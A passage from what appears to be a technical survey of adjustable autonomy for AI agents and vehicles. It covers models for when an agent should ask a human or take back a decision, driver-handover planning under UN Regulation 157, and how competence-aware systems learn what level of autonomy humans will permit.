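The second version used a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting. The states recorded details such as the time, the user's location and any reply. The model penalized rescheduling, keeping people waiting and contacting the user, and it ruled out a fourth postponement. Its policy could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still elsewhere, and ask again.

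Scerri and colleagues also used their model to score simpler strategies. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking without ever taking the decision back scored −277, and asking and then acting alone scored 41.9. Adding a postponement to the last strategy raised its score only to 42.05. If the user was away from the department, the postponement lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0, so a useful step can be wrong in a slightly different situation.

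The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. None of the four serious mistakes happened again. Most of the remaining errors were requests that came a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is good evidence that the second version was usable, but weaker evidence that its decisions were the best ones. The users included the developers, nobody ran the two versions side by side, and some users started arriving early so that Friday would not delay the meeting.

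As the developers raised the penalty for rescheduling in the model, Friday consulted the user in more states at first and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm and Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should not reschedule, so it again had less need to ask.

Friday also ran auctions to choose presenters for research meetings, but it turned out not to need a decision process to determine when to stop accepting bids. The costs and the pattern of bids hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the developers replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided alone. In three logged auctions, the original program had closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining. Tests on the logs showed that the short program would have closed it with 26%, 20%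 and 23% remaining.

### When to stop waiting

A strategy such as HA needs a time at which the agent takes the decision back. Let *f(t)* be the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *S(t)* the probability that no reply has come by then, and *W(t)* the total cost of waiting until then. If *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the values of a decision by the human and by the agent, the expected utility of waiting until a deadline *d* is

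∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*d*</sup> *f(t)* [*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *W(t)*] d*t* + *S(d)* [*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W(d)*].

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case in which the agent has to decide. Scerri and colleagues point out that the best deadline can come from differentiating this expression. If the two values do not change over time, the derivative is

*f(d)* (*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *Q*<sub>A</sub>) − *S(d) W′(d)*.

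Dividing *f(d)* by *S(d)* gives the reply rate, the chance per minute that a reply arrives now, given that none has arrived yet. The agent should keep waiting while the reply rate times the benefit of a reply is greater than the loss from waiting another minute, and stop when the loss becomes greater.

In the earlier example, a reply is worth $15. Suppose replies take 10 minutes on average and the reply rate stays at 0.1 per minute however long the agent has waited. Another minute of waiting is then always worth $1.50. If each minute costs $0.50, the agent should never stop waiting. After an hour without an answer it has spent $30, but it can't recover that money by stopping, and the next minute is still worth more than it costs.

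A rising cost per minute of waiting creates a deadline. If the cost starts at $0.50 per minute and rises by $0.10 every minute, it reaches $1.50 after 10 minutes, and the agent should then decide alone. With this deadline, asking is worth $3.68 on average before the $3 cost of the interruption, a net gain of $0.68. Without a deadline, waiting would cost $15 on average, which cancels the benefit of the reply, so the agent would lose the $3. A falling reply rate also creates a deadline, which is why the agent in the example of quick and slow replies stopped waiting after 2 minutes.

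The same method gives the value of postponing. Suppose the 10 minutes are up and the agent can pay to push everything back by another 10, so that waiting drops back to $0.50 a minute. Postponing would put the agent back where it was just after asking, and the extra time is worth $3.68. The agent should postpone if doing so costs less than that.

But if every postponement costs the same $2, the calculation gives the same answer each time, and the agent keeps postponing until somebody replies. In practice, each postponement annoys people more than the last, so the cost has to rise. In Electric Elves, it rose with each postponement up to the third.

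These calculations treat each decision separately, but if an agent sends its user twenty requests at once, each reply will probably take longer than a reply to a single request. Scerri and colleagues left this problem for later work. Mirsky and colleagues note that agents built on language models also have to allow for actions already under way when a reply arrives.

### Building up attention

Taking over a moving robot requires more preparation than answering a question about a meeting. The mixed MDP of Mouaddib and colleagues includes this preparation in its state. Each state is a pair (*s, i*), where *s* describes the robot and its surroundings and *i* is the supervisor's level of attention, from 0 to *n*. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the supervisor can control the robot only at level *n*.

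While the robot is in control, it accompanies each action with a request to raise, lower or maintain the supervisor's level of attention. While the supervisor is in control, attention can stay at the highest level or drop directly to any lower one. The cost of a step depends on the attention level as well as the action, so keeping a person alert adds to the total even if they are not used. The supervisor may refuse a request or be too busy to meet it, and the model gives a probability for each change of level.

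As an invented example, suppose the supervisor must move up three levels to be ready, and each request has an 80% chance of raising them one level. The probability that the supervisor is ready is 51% after three steps, 82% after four and 94% after five. A robot approaching difficult ground should therefore start sending requests about five steps ahead if a late takeover would have serious consequences. If a late takeover would only cause a short pause, the robot can start later and save some of the supervisor's time. It can also stop partway through if the difficulty disappears. Wray's transfer function *ρ*, by contrast, gives only the probability of each outcome once an attempt is over.

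Mouaddib and colleagues tested the idea on a robot that had to take pictures at three places on a 7 × 7 grid where some cells were hard to cross. They report that a real robot drove itself through the open areas and asked for help in the difficult ones. They give no measurements or comparison with a simpler rule, so the test shows that the method can run on a robot but not how much it helps.

The model also needs a measure of attention. Mouaddib and colleagues suggest using how often the supervisor checks on the robot, or the longest time the supervisor may neglect it. Both are easier to observe than attention itself, but a person can look at a screen every minute without understanding what is on it.

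### Ordered objectives

The rules so far express every cost in one unit, such as dollars, but some costs are hard to convert. A designer may not know how many extra minutes of travel are worth accepting to avoid one minute of driving by a tired person. Wray avoids the conversion by ranking the objectives and giving the first one some *slack*, an amount by which its result may fall short of the best possible.

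His main example is a route planner for a car whose driver gets tired. The driver starts attentive, becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step, and doesn't recover during the trip. At each junction, the policy selects both a road and who drives along it. The first objective is to minimise travel time. The second penalises time the human spends driving while tired, or driving on a road where the car could have driven itself. The planner finds the shortest travel time, adds the slack, and chooses the policy that does best on the second objective within that limit.

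Suppose a tired driver has three routes, again with invented numbers:

| Route | Travel time | Tired driving |
|---|---|---|
| Side streets | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Mixed | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Main roads | 30 minutes | 0 minutes |

The planner chooses the side streets with no slack, the mixed route with 5 minutes of slack, and the main roads with 10 minutes or more. A single-objective planner would instead need a weight for tired driving, set as the number of minutes of travel time that each tired minute counts as. It would choose the mixed route for any weight between 0.375 and 1.75. Most drivers could probably say how much longer a trip may take, but few could give that weight.

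The drawback is that the planner will use the slack for any improvement, however small. If a fourth route took 25 minutes, with 3 minutes and 50 seconds of tired driving, the planner would choose it over the mixed route, adding two minutes to the trip to avoid ten seconds of tired driving.

Calculating the best policy under a limit on the whole trip is also difficult, so Wray's experiments use an approximation. At each junction, the planner keeps only the actions whose expected travel time is within a small allowance of the best. To guarantee that the total stays within the slack *δ*, the allowance has to be (1 − *γ*)*δ*, where *γ* is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later travel time less weight. This rule excludes many acceptable routes. If *γ* is 0.99 and the slack is 300 seconds, the allowance is only 3 seconds per junction, so the planner would reject a single 60-second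 detour even if it used no other slack on the trip.

Wray ran the planner on road maps of ten cities. In the policies he shows, tired drivers get routes with more self-driving than attentive drivers do. In a second version, the car must infer tiredness from a sensor that is right 75% of the time. For Boston, he shows how the policy changes as the probability that the driver is tired rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The experiments involved no real drivers and measured how fast the planner runs and how it scores on its own objectives. The planner assumes that every handover succeeds, so it may choose a route that depends on a tired driver taking the wheel at once.

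Electric Elves used a stricter ordering with no slack. The assistant first avoided everything its user had forbidden, then met as many of the user's requirements as it could, and only then maximised expected utility. This ordering suits prohibitions because saving time should never justify an exception.

### When both sides can act

In the rules above, a single policy determines when to attempt a transfer. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, by Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan, also lets the human override the machine. It models this as a game called Flip-Team, in which the human and the machine each choose at every step whether to act on control or stay idle, and the shared objective is to minimise total cost.

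Suppose the machine is in control. Let *Δ* be the expected future saving if the human had control instead, *h* the cost to the human of switching, and *a* the cost to the machine. There are three sensible options:

- If both stay idle, nothing changes.
- If the human tries to take over alone, the attempt costs *h* and succeeds with probability *p*, so the net gain is *pΔ* − *h*.
- If both agree to a handover, it always succeeds and costs *h* + *a*, so the net gain is *Δ* − *h* − *a*.

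Trying alone is better than doing nothing if *Δ* is greater than *h/p*. An agreed handover is better than trying alone if *Δ* is greater than *a*/(1 − *p*). The human should therefore act alone only when *Δ* lies between these two values. This range exists only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which Banik and Hovakimyan call the critical threshold.

In their main example, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so the threshold for *p* is 0.6. With *p* = 0.7, the human should leave the machine in control while *Δ* is below 0.43, try to take over alone between 0.43 and 0.67, and arrange an agreed handover above that. With *p* = 0.3, trying alone is never the best choice, and an agreed handover is worthwhile once *Δ* exceeds *h* + *a* = 0.5. The switching condition in Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem gives 0.29 here, which is too low. At *Δ* = 0.4, for example, the handover's penalty of 0.5 would exceed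 its benefit of 0.4.

Banik and Hovakimyan describe *p* as the human's inclination to intervene, but in their equations it functions as the chance that a takeover succeeds, because the human has already decided to take over and incurs *h* whether or not the attempt works. The difference matters because an alarm might make a reluctant person more willing to step in, but it would not repair an unreliable control link. They propose estimating *p* from how often the human has intervened and alerting the human if the estimate falls below the threshold.

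They tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The simulated human corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and the machine did so more slowly and cheaply. Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team had the lowest average cost:

| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
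| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over above a fixed error | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the machine always in control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which the results do not support. Switching at a fixed error threshold did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the threshold rule switched only about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches probably mattered more than their number. They tested only one threshold value, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

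The comparison also favours Flip-Team because Flip-Team is given the exact value of *p* at every moment, which no real system would have. Each run lasts three seconds, hardly enough time for a real operator to notice a problem, take control and give it back. Flip-Team also assumes that a handover succeeds immediately whenever both sides agree to it, but a driver who agrees to take the wheel may need several seconds to work out what is happening on the road.

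## How a handover is carried out

When a car needs its driver to take the wheel, the driver must respond before the current road ends. The car can choose which messages to send and how long to keep trying. Wray models these choices as a separate POMDP, which starts when the route planner requests a transfer. The attempt ends when the driver takes over, when the car stops asking and pulls over, or when time runs out with the car still driving.

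### The handover model

While an attempt is under way, the state records:

- how many seconds are left
- the driver's condition, such as attentive or distracted
- the last message the car sent
- how long ago the car sent it.

Every second, the car can send a message, stay silent or abort. Each message has a penalty for how much it annoys the driver. A continuous alarm gets attention but is unpleasant, while a blinking light is less unpleasant but easier to miss.

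Three sets of probabilities complete the model. The first gives the chance that the driver takes control in the next second, which depends on the driver's condition, the last message and how long ago it was sent. The second gives the chance that the driver's condition changes, for instance because an alarm makes a distracted driver look up. The third gives how often sensors, such as an eye tracker, produce each reading for each condition.

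In the model, only the driver's condition is hidden from the car. The car has access to the time and its own messages, and it can detect when control has changed. It starts by assigning equal probability to every possible driver condition. The same model also covers handovers from the driver to the car.

### An unanswered request

In an example with invented numbers, the car has 12 seconds left and can send one message every 4 seconds. The driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted and stays that way. If no message works, the car pulls over and incurs a penalty of 20.

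| Message | Cost | Chance an attentive driver takes over | Chance a distracted driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 70% | 20% |
| Chime | 3 | 80% | 40% |
| Alarm | 6 | 90% | 60% |

The car also has the cabin camera from the earlier example, which reports that the driver is looking away 10% of the time for attentive drivers and 60% of the time for distracted ones. With these numbers, the policy with the lowest expected cost produces the following episode:

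1. The car turns on the light, because it is cheap and there is time for two more messages. The driver does not respond, which lowers the probability that the driver is attentive from 0.5 to 0.27. The camera then reports that the driver is looking away, and the probability falls to 0.06.
2. The car sounds the chime. An alarm would be more likely to work, but the car can still use it in the next step. If the camera had shown the driver watching the road, the probability would have been 0.46 and the best choice would have been the light again. The driver still does not respond and is still looking away, so the probability falls below 0.01.
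3. The car sounds the alarm. With a driver who is almost certainly distracted, this costs about 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, including the risk of having to stop. Another chime would cost about 3 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.
4. The driver does not respond to the alarm, and the car pulls over.

The messages become more insistent because each unanswered one makes it more likely that the driver is distracted and leaves fewer chances to get the driver's attention.

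The cost of 20 for pulling over is an addition to Wray's cost function. His version assigns a cost to messages and heavy penalties to failure and to aborting while time remains, but it has no cost for aborting at the last moment and no reward for success. Under that function as written, the lowest-cost policy is to send no messages and pull over when time runs out, because sending nothing has almost no cost. To make messages worth sending, a designer has to add a cost for stopping or a reward for success.

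### From the handover to the route

The route planner needs only the transfer function *ρ*, the probability that each actor ends up in control. Wray estimates it by simulating the solved handover model many times and counting how the runs end. In the example, about 887 of every 1,000 runs would end with the driver in control and 113 with the car parked.

These probabilities depend on the road, because the handover must be completed in the time the car takes to drive along it. If the road took 8 seconds instead of 12, the best policy would be a light followed by an alarm, and the chance of success would fall from 89% to 82.5%. The planner may therefore choose a longer road if it gives the driver more time.

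Planning the route and the handover together would give the car more information at every step but make the problem much larger. Route decisions span minutes or hours, while a handover requires a decision every second. In Pittsburgh, Wray's smallest city, combining the two would multiply the number of states by 387, from 198 to about 76,000. Most handovers also depend on the time available and conditions such as speed or a bend in the road, and have little to do with the destination. A designer can therefore solve the handover model in advance for a few typical situations and reuse the results.

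The separation loses some information. Wray's starting belief gives equal weight to every driver condition, even if the driver has just ignored several messages. In the example, a driver who has let the car pull over has about a 4% chance of being attentive. If that driver's condition does not change, the next attempt has a 79% chance of success, but the route planner would still use 89%.

The combined model nevertheless guarantees that the car never continues onto a road it can't handle. When the clock reaches zero, aborting carries no penalty, while another message carries one and might fail, so the best policy always aborts, however the driver behaves. Wray's proof that the system is strong relies on this. The guarantee still holds if stopping carries a penalty, as long as the penalty for failure is large enough. In the example, one last alarm to an attentive driver would incur a penalty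 of 6 plus a tenth of the penalty for failure, so stopping is better if the penalty for failure is above 140.

The proof applies to the best policy, but Wray's experiments use an approximate solver for the handover. A designer who wants the guarantee in practice could program the final abort as a fixed rule.

### The ten-city test

Wray tested the combined model on parts of the road networks of ten US cities, using data from OpenStreetMap. He chose a distant start and destination in each city and assumed the driver would prefer the car to drive on main roads with a speed limit of at least 30. He compared a driver following GPS directions, the car on its own, and the two together, with 100 simulated trials per city. The last column below gives the share of time the car drove itself on roads where it could.

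| City | Driver alone | Car alone | Both | Self-driving share with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 128 s | Cannot arrive | 128 s | 13% |
| Baltimore | 146 s | 232 s | 154 s | 46% |
| Boston | 136 s | Cannot arrive | 140 s | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 s | Cannot arrive | 142 s | 85% |
| Denver | 128 s | Cannot arrive | 132 s | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 120 s | Cannot arrive | 120 s | 42% |
| New York City | 294 s | Cannot arrive | 313 s | 54% |
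| Pittsburgh | 81 s | Cannot arrive | 89 s | 8% |
| San Francisco | 151 s | 183 s | 174 s | 80% |
| Seattle | 111 s | 138 s | 111 s | 0% |

The car could reach its destination alone in only three cities, and it took much longer than the driver did in those cities, but the car and driver together always arrived. Wray concludes that the car drove itself for large portions of the route, but its share ranged from 0% in Seattle to 95% in Boston, with an average of 50%. Trips with both took 109 seconds (8%) longer in total than trips with the driver alone, and Chicago accounted for 43 of those seconds.

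The route planner is supposed to minimize travel time alone and to prefer self-driving only when two options are equally fast. Since it can always leave the driver at the wheel, its best plan should never be slower on average than the driver alone, but in seven cities it was. The preference for self-driving probably had more influence in the experiments than it has in the written model.

The test used simulated drivers, so it shows that the planner can find workable routes on real maps but not that people would respond as the model assumes. Wray also connected the handover model to a driving simulator built around a real car, where a person received a request while reading. He reports no measurements from the simulator and leaves experiments with people to future work.

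### Taking the wheel and being ready to drive

In Wray's model, a handover succeeds once the driver takes control, even if the driver does not yet understand the traffic. Suppose a driver who has been reading grabs the wheel after 3 seconds but only understands what the surrounding cars are doing after 8. At 100 km/h, the car covers almost 140 metres in those 5 seconds. A measurement of takeover time that ends when the driver touches the wheel would leave them out, and so would a transfer function based on it.

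*Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, a student paper by Bakos from Delft, models the driver's response to a suggested switch separately from the driver's readiness. When the car suggests a switch, the simulated driver accepts with probability 0.8, refuses with probability 0.1 and otherwise doesn't answer. A driver busy with something else also needs 5 or 10 time steps to prepare. If the car hands over before then, the chance of an accident is 10% at every step until the driver is ready. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements, but a designer could improve Wray's model by adding readiness to the driver's condition and counting a handover as successful only when the driver is both in control and ready.

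The simulated car could also make an emergency stop. Bakos trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error, and compared it with a hand-written decision tree that stopped the car if neither actor could drive safely. The learned policy did worse, which Bakos attributes to a reward function based on intuition. This suggests that more computing power alone would not fix a handover model with badly chosen rewards.

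Readiness also depends on how much the driver trusts the car. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, studied drivers who take over because they are worried, without a takeover request from the car. They showed 100 online participants videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Each participant saw nine incidents, said whether they would take over, and rated their trust in the car on a seven-point scale after each one. A model that included trust predicted the decisions better than one based only on the type of incident. People were most likely to take over for pedestrians and least likely for trucks.

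Sheng and colleagues then used these results in a POMDP with trust as the hidden part of the state. Their trust-based route began with a truck and ended with a pedestrian, and the route planned without trust reversed the two. Both routes also included an obstacle and an empty stretch of road. Twenty-two people drove in a simulator, 11 on each route. Those on the trust-based route took over less often and gave more positive answers afterwards. They also scored higher under the planner's reward function, a difference significant at the 1% level.

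The order of events seems to matter, since average trust fell sharply among participants who met the pedestrian first. The scores are harder to interpret, because both routes had the same maximum score and participants lost points only by taking over, since manual driving earned nothing. This scoring makes sense in a simulation where the car handles every incident safely, but with a less reliable car, some of those takeovers might prevent a crash. The study also had few participants, with an average age of about 24, and did not test how quickly or well people respond to a request. Still, its results give a reason to carry information about the driver from one part of the trip to the next, which Wray's separate handover model does not do.

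### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. United Nations records list 57 parties to the regulation. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. A later supplement, *UN R157* (2025) from WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, mainly restricts where the car may change lanes.

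The regulation calls the request to take over a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, its version of a safe stop. The 2023 amendments set this timetable:

| Time after the demand begins | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Give a visual warning together with sound or vibration, and suspend films or other activities on the car's displays |
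| Within 4 seconds | Make the warning more insistent and include a vibration or other physical signal |
| After at least 10 seconds | Begin the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

The car keeps driving during the demand and may slow down, but it should not normally stop. If the vehicle or the system fails severely, however, the manoeuvre may begin at once. During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over before it stops. Afterwards, the car may not move off without the driver's input, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

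When the system demands a takeover, it must confirm that the driver is attentive as well as touching the wheel, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Gaze is better evidence of readiness than hand position, although a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic. Once the driver has control, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, and systems such as emergency braking stay on. These rules give some protection against poor driving just after a takeover.

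The car also has to monitor the driver before it needs help. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues a transition demand if the driver's seat is empty for one second.

The timetable resembles Wray's escalating messages but does not adapt to the driver in the same way. Wray's car can sound an alarm immediately if the driver looks distracted, or repeat a gentle signal if the driver looks attentive. An inspector can check the regulation's deadlines without having to trust a model of the driver. Manufacturers could still use a model like Wray's to choose the signals within those deadlines.

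The regulation is stricter about the time needed to stop. When the need for a driver is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the car must send the demand early enough to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres during the 10-second wait and needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s². If it did not slow down during the wait, it would have to send the demand at least 520 metres ahead, about 19 seconds before it came to rest. Wray's model allows messages until the last second because it treats pulling over as instantaneous. For a car at this speed, the clock in the handover model would have to run out at least nine seconds before the end of the road.

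### What makes a stop safe

The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk as much as possible *under the circumstances*. This could be a hard shoulder or the lane the car is already in, whereas Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always pull over safely. A stationary car in a motorway lane may be safer than one driving blindly, but other drivers can still crash into it.

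Cars approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that they can reach a shoulder or a slower lane. There may still be no shoulder, or no gap in the traffic. Changing lanes also creates a risk, because the car is allowed to make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² in an ordinary lane change. The car must also spend at least three seconds in the manoeuvre before starting to change lanes, unless waiting would be worse or the change is as safe as an ordinary one.

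A fault that makes the car ask for help can also make it harder for the car to stop safely. A car that can no longer see the lane markings may need them to find the shoulder, and one with failing brakes may be unable to slow down as planned. Designers therefore have to check that the equipment needed to stop will still work in the situations that cause a handover to fail. Someone also has to decide when to stop waiting for the driver, because an unconscious driver cannot respond to further messages and the car will still be on the motorway.

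The danger of a stop should also affect the handover that comes before it. Suppose the car in the 12-second example is in a tunnel with no shoulder, and stopping there carries a penalty of 200 instead of 20. The best policy is then to sound the alarm at every step, which lowers the chance of having to stop from 11% to 3%. A single handover model for all roads would miss this difference, so the designer should solve the model separately for places where stopping is easy and places where it is dangerous. The car could also request the handover before it enters the tunnel, while it still has somewhere to pull over.

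Software agents face a similar problem when they pause during a task. Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format and stops after 6,000 to ask for approval. Programs that expect either format will fail on some of the records. If the agent has made its changes within a database transaction, which applies either all of them or none, it can cancel the transaction and restore the old records. But if it keeps the transaction open while it waits, it may lock the records so that no one else can use them. Cancelling also doesn't undo effects outside the database, such as emails the agent has already sent to customers.

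The agent can avoid much of this by asking for approval before it starts. It can also divide the work into batches that each leave the database usable, and pause only between them.

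## Learning how much autonomy to allow

A software agent that asks for approval before every batch of records will usually get the same answer, and each answer takes someone's time. The agent could use a cost-benefit rule to decide which requests to make, but only if it already had good estimates of how the human will respond. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns these estimates as it works. It starts with limited permission, records when people approve, refuse or step in, and asks for more freedom where that would save effort.

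### Competence-aware systems

A *competence-aware system* combines three models:

- The *domain model* describes the task as if the agent worked alone. It is a stochastic shortest path problem with transition probabilities *T* and costs *C*.
- The *autonomy model* lists the available levels of autonomy. Its *autonomy profile*, *κ(s, a)*, gives the levels at which the agent may take action *a* in state *s*, and a function *μ* gives the cost of working at each level.
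- The *human feedback model* contains the probability *λ* of each response from the human, the cost *b* of the human's involvement, and the probability *τ(s, a, s′)* that the system ends up in state *s′* if the human takes over.

Basich and colleagues write the human's cost as *ρ*, but Wray uses that letter for the transfer function, so *b* is clearer.

The agent has to estimate *λ* and *τ* from experience. The profile sets limits for each action in each state, so a robot may be allowed to cross an empty hall unsupervised but need approval to open the door at the end. Some limits, such as legal ones, are permanent, while others are precautions that people can relax later.

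As in Wray's model, the planner pairs each state with the level of the previous action, and each action with the level at which to carry it out. The cost can therefore depend on whether the level changes, for instance because a person has to walk over before they can start watching. Basich and colleagues do not model the handover itself, so a human who overrides the agent gains control immediately.

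### The four levels

Their main example has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the human does | Possible feedback | Probability of reaching *s′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Carries out the action | None | *τ(s, a, s′)* |
| 1: verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval | *λ*(approval) *T(s, a, s′)* + *λ*(disapproval) [*s′* = *s*] |
| 2: supervised | Watches and can override | Override or no signal | *λ*(no signal) *T(s, a, s′)* + *λ*(override) *τ(s, a, s′)* |
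| 3: unsupervised | Nothing | None | *T(s, a, s′)* |

The bracket in the second row equals 1 if *s′* = *s* and 0 otherwise, because a refusal leaves the state unchanged. In Baum and Laux's terms, the human is in the loop at level 1 and on the loop at level 2.

The total cost of an action combines *C*, *μ* and *b*, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. The agent chooses the actions and levels with the lowest expected total cost, within the limits of the profile.

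Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot can open a door in 0.5 minutes. A person who has to come and open it takes 5 minutes. Answering a request takes the person 1 minute, and after a refusal they still have to come. Watching the robot takes 2 minutes, and a person who overrides it needs another 3 to open the door. If the person approves 90% of requests and overrides 10% of supervised attempts, the average costs are:

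- 5 minutes with no autonomy
- 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.95 minutes with approval first
- 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.75 minutes under supervision
- 0.5 minutes unsupervised.

If the robot may not yet open doors unsupervised, it should ask for approval, even though supervised operation is a higher level of autonomy. If the person approved only 10% of requests, asking first would take 5.55 minutes on average, so the robot should call the person straight away.

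### Gated exploration

An agent that has never worked at a given level of autonomy has little basis for predicting how people will respond when it does. Reinforcement learning programs often fill such gaps by trying options at random, but a robot should not learn this way whether it can cross a road unsupervised. Basich and colleagues propose *gated exploration*, in which the agent must get a human's permission before trying a level that the profile does not yet allow.

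The agent explores only the levels next to its current one, so a robot that needs approval (level 1) has to work under supervision before it can work alone. The agent weights each neighbouring level by *e* to the power of minus its expected cost, which favours levels with a lower expected cost. At the door, a robot at level 1 would compare manual operation at 5 minutes with supervision at 2.75 minutes, and would choose supervision about nine times out of ten when it explored.

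A starting profile that fixes one level of autonomy for every action makes planning easy but may exclude the best level. A profile with no limits always includes the best policy, but the agent takes longer to learn and may act dangerously while learning. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones where testing has shown little risk, perhaps on a highway.

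### The convergence theorem

Basich and colleagues define the system's *competence* for an action as the level with the lowest expected cost, assuming the agent knows exactly how likely each human response is:

*χ(s, a)* = arg min over *l* of *q(s, a, l; λ*<sub>H</sub>*)*.

Here *l* is a level, *q* is the expected cost of taking the action at that level and continuing to the goal, and *λ*<sub>H</sub> is the human's true pattern of feedback. The state *s* includes the previous level. A system is *level-optimal* if it works at its competence in every state.

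The theorem says that a system with gated exploration will converge to level-optimality, whatever it first assumed about the human's feedback, under these conditions:

- The human is consistent. Given the same question twice and no new information, they answer differently with only a small probability *ε*.
- The human's feedback follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation.
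- Every combination of state and action keeps occurring, and the agent's estimates of the feedback converge.
- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the starting profile to the best level, and the human is willing to permit each level in the chain.

The proof first shows that, with enough feedback, the agent's estimates approach the human's true probabilities, so the agent can calculate the lowest-cost level. It then shows that the agent always has some chance of proposing a neighbouring level and getting permission, so it eventually reaches the lowest-cost one.

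The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and a single unacceptable intermediate level can prevent it. Suppose a manager would accept a robot that asks first (level 1) or one that works alone (level 3), but refuses to pay anyone to watch it work (level 2). A robot at level 1 can only reach level 3 through level 2, so it will keep asking for approval indefinitely.

Requiring fixed feedback is demanding because it implies that the human understands the system from the start. Basich and colleagues reply that people who are still learning about a system will settle into a stable pattern of feedback, as long as the system's abilities stay the same. They suggest a training period and standard criteria for feedback to speed this up. With a software agent, people may not have time to settle if the developer keeps replacing the underlying model.

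### Delivery and overtaking

Basich and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a delivery robot crossed roads and opened doors on a campus. The doors were blue, green or red, but the meaning of each colour changed from building to building. Visibility varied between crossings, but the robot's model did not include it. At doors and crossings the robot could initially use only levels 0 and 1, and everywhere else it could work unsupervised.

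When the robot repeated the same delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows:

| Share of actions | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

Supervision accounted for half of all actions in episode 25 and had disappeared by episode 100. By then the robot either handled an obstacle alone or left it to a person. Basich and colleagues attribute this to the costs in this task and do not expect the middle levels of autonomy to disappear everywhere.

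On the repeated delivery, the robot was level-optimal by episode 150 in almost all the states its policy could still reach, after about 275 feedback signals. Across the whole campus, the figure stayed at about 90% because the robot had stopped visiting most places. With random deliveries, it was level-optimal in 95% of states across the campus by episode 150 and in nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 signals. That is fewer than one signal per delivery on average. A low count does not mean that people had little to do, because one action in eight on the repeated delivery was still manual at the end.

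The second simulated task was more dangerous. A self-driving car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle blocking its own. Another vehicle could then fill the space behind the obstacle, leaving the car no way back. Before it entered the oncoming lane, the car could use level 0 or 1. Once there, it could use level 0 or 2, since it was no longer safe to stop and wait for an answer.

The designers also limited how far the car could generalise. Approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not count as evidence for other distances, but the car could apply what it had learned on one single-lane road to another. It reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, most of them in the first 20 episodes, and eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision. It had visited the remaining states too rarely to learn from them, or never. On a real road,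 rare states could include some of the most dangerous ones.

The method can work with only 60 signals because it learns what the human will allow and relies on the human to know what is safe. Sixty signals would be very little evidence that overtaking itself is safe. If a car overtakes 60 times without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a crash.

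### Misinformed supervisors

"Competence" in this theory therefore describes the human and the agent together. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor who misunderstands the system's abilities can lower its competence.

Suppose the delivery robot can open a certain door 99% of the time, but the person in charge believes it will break the handle and refuses 90% of its requests. The robot learns that asking for permission takes 5.55 minutes on average and calling the person takes 5, so it always calls. It spends ten times as long on each door as it needs to, even though calling is the best choice available with this supervisor.

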